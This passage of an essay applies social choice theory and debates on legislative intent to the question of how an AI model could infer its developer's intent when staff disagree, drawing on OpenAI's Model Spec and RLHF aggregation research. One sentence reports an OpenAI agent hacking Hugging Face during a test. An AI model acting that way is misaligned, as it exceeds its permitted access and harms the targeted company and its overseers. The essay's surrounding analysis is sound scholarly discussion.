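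But if the company turned each average into a yes or a no by accepting whatever was above 50%, it would accept *P*, accept *Q* and deny that both are true, which is the dilemma again. Similarly, employees can favor a plan more or less strongly, and the company can average their enthusiasm, but it must then either adopt the plan or not. Pettit also describes a group's intentions as either on or off. Intentions therefore resemble judgments more than probabilities, although they don't have to be complete or include everything that follows from them.

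### The debate about legislatures

Lawyers have long argued about whether a group can have a single intent. When a statute is unclear, courts often ask what the legislature intended. But a legislature may have hundreds of members, who vote for the same bill for different reasons and sometimes without reading it.

The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle argued in a 1992 article that Congress is a "they", not an "it". Its members have intentions, but he thinks it is a mistake to attribute one to Congress itself. His case draws on Arrow's theorem and related results about majority voting. A majority may have preferred another bill to the one that passed, and the outcome can depend on the agenda, so he thinks a statute doesn't reveal any single purpose behind it.

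Richard Ekins, a legal scholar, defends legislative intent in *The Nature of Legislative Intent* (2012). He argues that legislators share a standing intention to make law by a certain procedure, even if their motives differ and some of them dislike the bill. In this procedure, someone puts forward a reasoned proposal that the others can understand, and a majority votes to adopt it. On his account, when a bill passes, the legislature intends to change the law as the proposal sets out. Members who voted against the bill are still part of this, because they accept the procedure.

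Ekins's answer doesn't require a group mind, and it accounts well for legislators who support the same bill for different reasons. It also partly answers Shepsle. A legislature can have a plan when it passes a bill even if a majority might have preferred another bill, just as a person can have a plan even if they could easily have chosen a different one.

Ekins's account is less convincing if a bill is made up of amendments that passed with different majorities. There may then be reasons for each part but no reasoned proposal behind the whole. Ekins can reply that legislators usually vote on the complete bill at the end and ought to reject it if the parts don't fit together, but this works only if they notice that the parts don't fit.

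### Does it matter that a company has a boss?

An AI developer has a hierarchy, whereas legislators have equal votes and nobody can tell them what they collectively meant. If a chief executive approves the whole specification, we can ask about one person's intentions, and Shepsle's argument applies much less. Her approval is still weak evidence of what she intended on details, because she may have signed a long document without thinking about tidy-up requests.

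When OpenAI's stakeholders approve an update to the Model Spec, their approval is something like the final vote on a bill. If they approve the text as a whole and accept its reasons, Ekins's account fits them well. They could share an intention to adopt it even if each would have written it differently. If the lawyers check only the legal passages and the safety team only the safety passages, they share no proposal about how the passages work together. It would then be hard to say that the approvers intended a conclusion that needs passages from both.

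Pettit's argument can also apply to a hierarchy. He begins with members who all have equal votes, but later allows some to decide while others endorse the result only by not using their power to object or leave. He requires it to be common knowledge that they have this power. Employees who have never heard of the deletion rule can't object to it, though they might still be endorsing the procedure that led to it.

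A company can also order a revision much more easily than a legislature can amend a statute. For Pettit, finding and correcting its own inconsistencies is what makes a group an agent. Szigeti would describe such a correction as an executive reading a complaint and telling an engineer to change the rule.

Whichever description is right, the company can have an intention that nobody holds only until someone with the authority to change it finds out. If the executive learns about the deletions and stops them, the company no longer intends them. If she lets them continue, perhaps because a revision would upset other rules, then at least one employee now intends them in her official role, whatever she privately thinks. The deletions are also easiest to describe as an oversight before she learns about them.

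## What should an AI make of its developer's intent when staff views conflict?

A model often has to respond to a user before any executive learns that the company's rules conflict. If its job is to do what its developer intends, it needs a way to work out that intent when the staff disagree.

According to the news outlet CNA, OpenAI calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation of its Model Spec in the revision of October 29, 2026, and wants its models to understand what users, developers and OpenAI itself intend and value. "Developers" here means the businesses that build products on OpenAI's models. Infobae explains that OpenAI writes the document and sets the limits, and that those businesses and their users give instructions within them.

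OpenAI wants a model to work out what people want rather than obey them literally, and to use good judgment where its understanding is incomplete. For example, a model comparing job offers for someone may rely on their earlier remark that they like predictable hours, as long as it tells them about the assumption and lets them correct it.

### What OpenAI says about unclear instructions

According to Mowshowitz's summary of the revision, the model should cover every reading of an ambiguous request if it can. It should check with people who might not stand by their request after thinking it over and, where necessary, ask for clarification or offer something safer.

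In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI says that a model that takes instructions literally is least useful in the cases nobody foresaw, while one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces that person's judgment with its own. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that they may regret it, but it shouldn't act as though they had already changed their mind. OpenAI says the same approach should apply to its own instructions, including those in the Model Spec.

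When instructions conflict, OpenAI relies mainly on rank. Its *Model Release Notes* (2026) give the order as root, system, developer, user and guideline. Root rules come only from the Model Spec and nobody can override them in a conversation, while guidelines are defaults that are easy to override. Between instructions of the same rank, the later one takes precedence. Mowshowitz gives the example of a user who tells the model not to let them order sweets, then later asks it to order a lava cake. The model should order the cake if the user says to do so despite the earlier request, but should check first if the user doesn't mention that request.

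These rules wouldn't resolve the contradictory dosage guidance. The two conditions, the rule connecting them to the answer, and the refusal could all have the same rank and appear in the same edition, so none would outrank or replace another. In its March 2026 post, OpenAI says the Model Spec's preamble should help when it is unclear how to apply the document, and connects the preamble to OpenAI's goal of benefiting humanity. But each of the three dosage reviewers could claim to be benefiting humanity.

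### Would it help to know what everyone thinks?

Even with complete information about each dosage reviewer's beliefs, a model couldn't determine what to do, because the company's intent depends on how those beliefs are combined. The company wants the model to answer if the procedure is premise-based and to refuse if it is conclusion-based.

The model can work out the answer if it also has the whole procedure, including the order of the questions and any tie-breaker. The rule that the company adopts the closest consistent position isn't enough on its own, because three positions tie.

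A model that knew the reviewers' views could often work out the answer without knowing which of the two procedures the company used. Three reviewers can combine the four consistent positions in 64 ways, and the two procedures give the same answer in 58 of them. If every procedure the company might plausibly use gives the same answer, the model can reasonably treat that answer as what the company wants.

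Rankings raise the same difficulty. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example with 23 voters and three options, which could be three possible replies to a user:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
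| 2 | C | B | A |

Three well-known voting methods pick three different winners:

- *Borda count* gives two points for a first place and one for a second. C wins with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A.
- *Instant runoff* eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and passes those votes to each voter's next choice. A beats B by 12 votes to 11.
- *Ranked pairs* looks at the majorities, which form a cycle. It ignores the narrowest one, for A over B, and B wins.

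Conitzer and colleagues wrote the paper after a December 2023 workshop in Berkeley to persuade AI researchers to use *social choice theory*, the study of how groups combine their members' views. They cite List and Pettit's work as a warning that combining people's judgments naively can produce inconsistent conclusions, and say that social choice theory provides tools for avoiding this.

### What could "the developer's intent" mean?

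"Developer's intent" could refer to the staff's views. The dosage case would then involve three intents, and the model would have no single one to follow.

The developer's intent could also mean the output of an official procedure. Anthropic leans towards this meaning when it gives its official processes the final say on safety questions. Employees' private views then matter only as far as the procedure takes them into account. If the company votes on the two conditions, it intends the model to answer, even though most of the reviewers think it shouldn't.

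Finally, the developer's intent could refer to the published text. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes everything after its overview as "direct instructions to the model", and a model can follow an instruction without knowing why anyone wrote it. But if the text doesn't cover a case or contradicts itself, readers usually go back to asking what its writers meant.

The majority's view, the official vote and the published text can all differ. Suppose most of the reviewers want the model to refuse questions about dosage limits, the official vote on the conditions implies that it should answer, and an editor publishes an instruction to give the limits only to health professionals. The model should then answer a nurse according to both the vote and the text, but refuse a patient according to both the text and most of the reviewers.

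A model has good reason to start with the text, because users can read it and check whether the model follows it, which they can't do with a private vote. Where the text is unclear or contains an obvious slip, an official decision is the natural way to settle what it means. The staff's views are useful evidence about both the text and the decision, but a model that followed those views directly would bypass the company's procedure, and anyone could change its behavior by persuading it that most of the staff agreed with them.

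### Who chooses the procedure?

If a company's intent depends on its procedure for making decisions, the staff may disagree about that procedure too. They would then need another procedure to choose the first, and so on. Szigeti raised this regress against Pettit, and it threatens the claim that a model could find out what a company intends by learning how it decides.

The dosage reviewers could easily get stuck this way. Suppose they agree to take *P*, *Q* and *R* in turn and stand by their earlier votes, but have to vote on which question comes last. Each choice produces a different reviewer's position, so if they each vote for the choice that produces their own, each choice gets one vote. They would be tied on the order even though a majority of them already opposed answering.

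Pettit answered that settled practice can stop the regress. Authority can stop it too, for example if a company's board authorizes an executive to decide how staff will settle such questions. Neither solution requires anyone to combine the staff's views about procedures.

This is a good reply, but it makes the company's intent depend partly on who has authority or what people are used to doing, and the model can't learn either from the staff's views on dosage.

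A company's settled practice can also be hard to infer from its past decisions. Suppose the company has made ten unrelated decisions like the dosage one, each by three reviewers who were equally likely to hold any of the four consistent positions. The two procedures agree on 58 of the 64 possible combinations of positions, so there is about a 37% chance that both would fit all ten decisions. After twenty decisions, the chance would still be about 14%. If both fit, a model that knew every reviewer's views and every result couldn't tell what the company's practice implied for a case on which the procedures disagreed.

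Authority doesn't make a procedure for combining people's views neutral. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Baum and Slavkovik (2025) argue that choosing the procedure is itself a moral decision, as are the choices of whose views to count and how to measure them. One of their examples is an automated moderator deciding whether to remove a post containing the "Napalm Girl" photograph from the Vietnam War. The photograph is an important historical record, but it shows a naked child, and the person it shows is still alive.

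A designer who doesn't want to weigh these considerations could ask many people whether to remove the post. But she would then have to decide whom to ask and what to do when they disagreed. Baum and Slavkovik say that this "merely relocates" the moral problem, often to somewhere less visible. They mainly discuss the public's moral views, but the argument also applies to a company. An executive who tells the dosage reviewers to vote on the conditions instead of the answer makes the model more willing to give out dosage limits, even if she has no opinion about medicine.

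### Would a highly capable AI know what its makers meant?

An AI could know what its developer intends without being motivated to do it. This is a common reply to the suggestion that badly worded instructions are less worrying because a highly capable AI would know what its makers meant. CNA mentions, as background to OpenAI's October revision, that an OpenAI agent hacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Such an incident can happen even if a company's staff all agree about what they want.

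The discursive dilemma suggests another answer. On some questions, there may be nothing for the AI to know.

If the company voted on the two dosage conditions last week but nobody has told the model, there is a fact about what the company decided, and a more capable model might be able to infer it. If the company has never discussed dosage and has no procedure for such questions, a more capable model could learn more about the three reviewers, and perhaps predict everything they would say in a meeting. But it might find that their decision would depend on which question they took last. If nobody has planned a meeting or chosen an order, even a perfectly capable model could not infer which result the company intends.

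The model might predict that the staff would most likely take *R* last, but this would still be a prediction about a decision the company hasn't made. OpenAI tells its models not to confuse a predicted decision with an actual one when dealing with users, and says the same approach should apply to its own instructions.

If the model picks an answer anyway, it is making its own decision. It has to overrule a majority on *P*, *Q* or *R*, probably the same one in every similar conversation. That isn't necessarily wrong, since the developer may have authorized it. OpenAI asks its models to use judgment when they don't fully understand what people want, and Anthropic deliberately leaves many cases to Claude. But the developer still had no intent about dosage limits, and the model would mislead a user by claiming otherwise.

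The model may be able to learn plenty about its developer's intent on other questions. The three reviewers all accept the rule connecting the conditions to the answer, so the model can rule out any position that breaks it. They may also agree about almost everything outside medicine. A capable model would be good at finding such agreement and at noticing when an official decision had settled a dispute.

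### Does training settle the matter?

A company's staff may never resolve their disagreements, but training still has to combine people's judgments somehow to produce a model's behavior. In a common method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, annotators compare pairs of replies and choose the one they prefer. The company uses these choices to train a second model, the *reward model*, to score replies, then trains the main model to produce replies that score highly.

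*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys research that treats this process as preference aggregation. It points out that the usual method treats disagreement among annotators as noise, as if everyone were trying to report the same underlying truth. This resembles the assumption that a company's staff must have a single intent behind their different opinions. If annotators really want different things, fitting the reward model amounts to choosing between them, though the company may think it is only making an estimate.

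With unlimited comparisons and complete freedom in how it scores each reply, the standard reward model ranks replies exactly as Borda count would. A reply's Borda score here is the chance that a randomly chosen annotator prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative. If the 23 voters were the annotators, the scores would be 54% for C, 52% for B and 43% for A. Replies that most people find acceptable do well under this rule, even if few people love them, and critics complain that it favors bland ones.

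Many companies first reduce each comparison to the majority's preference. Training then follows *Copeland's rule*, which ranks replies by how many head-to-head contests they win. Since A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each reply wins one contest, and the three tie.

Halpern and colleagues also warn that near-copies of a reply can change the result. If the options include a slightly reworded copy of C and the 23 annotators split evenly between the two versions, B's score rises to 53.6% and C's falls to 52.9%, which puts B first. Repeating a question could similarly break the tie among the dosage reviewers.

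Most of this research concerns which replies annotators or the general public prefer. Conitzer and colleagues, for instance, want to consult the people an AI system will affect. Neither survey covers a company's employees voting on connected yes-or-no questions, so neither shows how often a developer's staff would contradict themselves as a group.

These papers come closest to discussing a developer's staff when they mention constitutions. Conitzer and colleagues quote Anthropic researchers who said they had put together an early constitution "in a fairly ad-hoc way", and ask how to combine different people's preferences into something more representative. Halpern and colleagues say in a footnote that a constitution is itself a product of combining preferences, and that someone still has to use discretion when its principles conflict.

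Training doesn't necessarily give the company an intent it lacked before. Suppose some of a model's training examples follow the company's rule against lecturing people about lawful plans, and others follow its example reply about the tobacco business, which opens with a lecture. The model's behavior may depend on how many examples of each kind it saw. A researcher could test the model to find out what behavior training had produced, but the company might never have chosen that behavior.

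### Ask, leave it open, or be careful?

A model that finds no settled intent still has to do something. It could ask, leave the question open, or take the more cautious option. How well each works depends on the case, as the dosage reviewers and the coding assistant show:

| | Stating dosage limits | Deleting unused files |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the user | They can explain why they want the figure, but not what the company wants | They can say whether to delete the files |
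| Leave it open | They don't get the figure, which amounts to a refusal | The files stay, and the project stays untidy |
| Act cautiously | Staff may disagree about which option is safer | Move the files to a folder that the user can check |

Asking the user is clearly the coding assistant's best option. The user owns the files and can settle the question in a few seconds, and a short interruption is much less harmful than losing a file. All three employees also wanted the assistant to check first.

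The dosage case is harder, because a model that says nothing about the limit has effectively refused. It can only leave the reason open. If it declines without claiming that the information is hard to find or that most people who ask mean harm, it avoids denying something that most of the reviewers believe. Being cautious doesn't give a clear answer either if some staff worry about misuse and others worry that a patient who isn't given a figure will guess.

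Sometimes the model can find a reply that the staff never considered. OpenAI's advice to cover every reading of an ambiguous request is a reason to look for one. The model might tell the user that the package leaflet gives the limits, and that a pharmacist can adjust them for age, weight and other medicines. Reviewer 2 thinks anyone can read the leaflet anyway, and Reviewer 3 wanted the figure to depend on the patient, so neither has an obvious reason to object. Reviewer 1 would probably find this reply less helpful than a number, but better than nothing. The model is still guessing what they would accept, and should be ready for the company to correct it.

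Baum and Slavkovik discuss similar options for a machine that has no morally acceptable choice. It could choose the least objectionable action, seek outside input or delay acting. They regard handling such a situation as itself a moral task, so a model doesn't escape responsibility by waiting. A patient who needs to know tonight whether another tablet is safe can't wait for the company's next meeting.

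A model can also raise the problem with the company. Under the October revision, GPT should flag its disagreements with decisions and support human correction, and a company could ask its models to report contradictory guidance in the same way. Staff can then answer the model if they have settled the question. Otherwise, the report gives them a reason to settle it, though that may take weeks.

A company could announce in advance what its models should do while a staff disagreement is unresolved. For example, it could tell them to refuse whenever the guidance conflicts and the user can't resolve the conflict. This would give the models an official rule, but one that works rather like the veto rule, since anyone who could keep a disagreement going could keep the models refusing.
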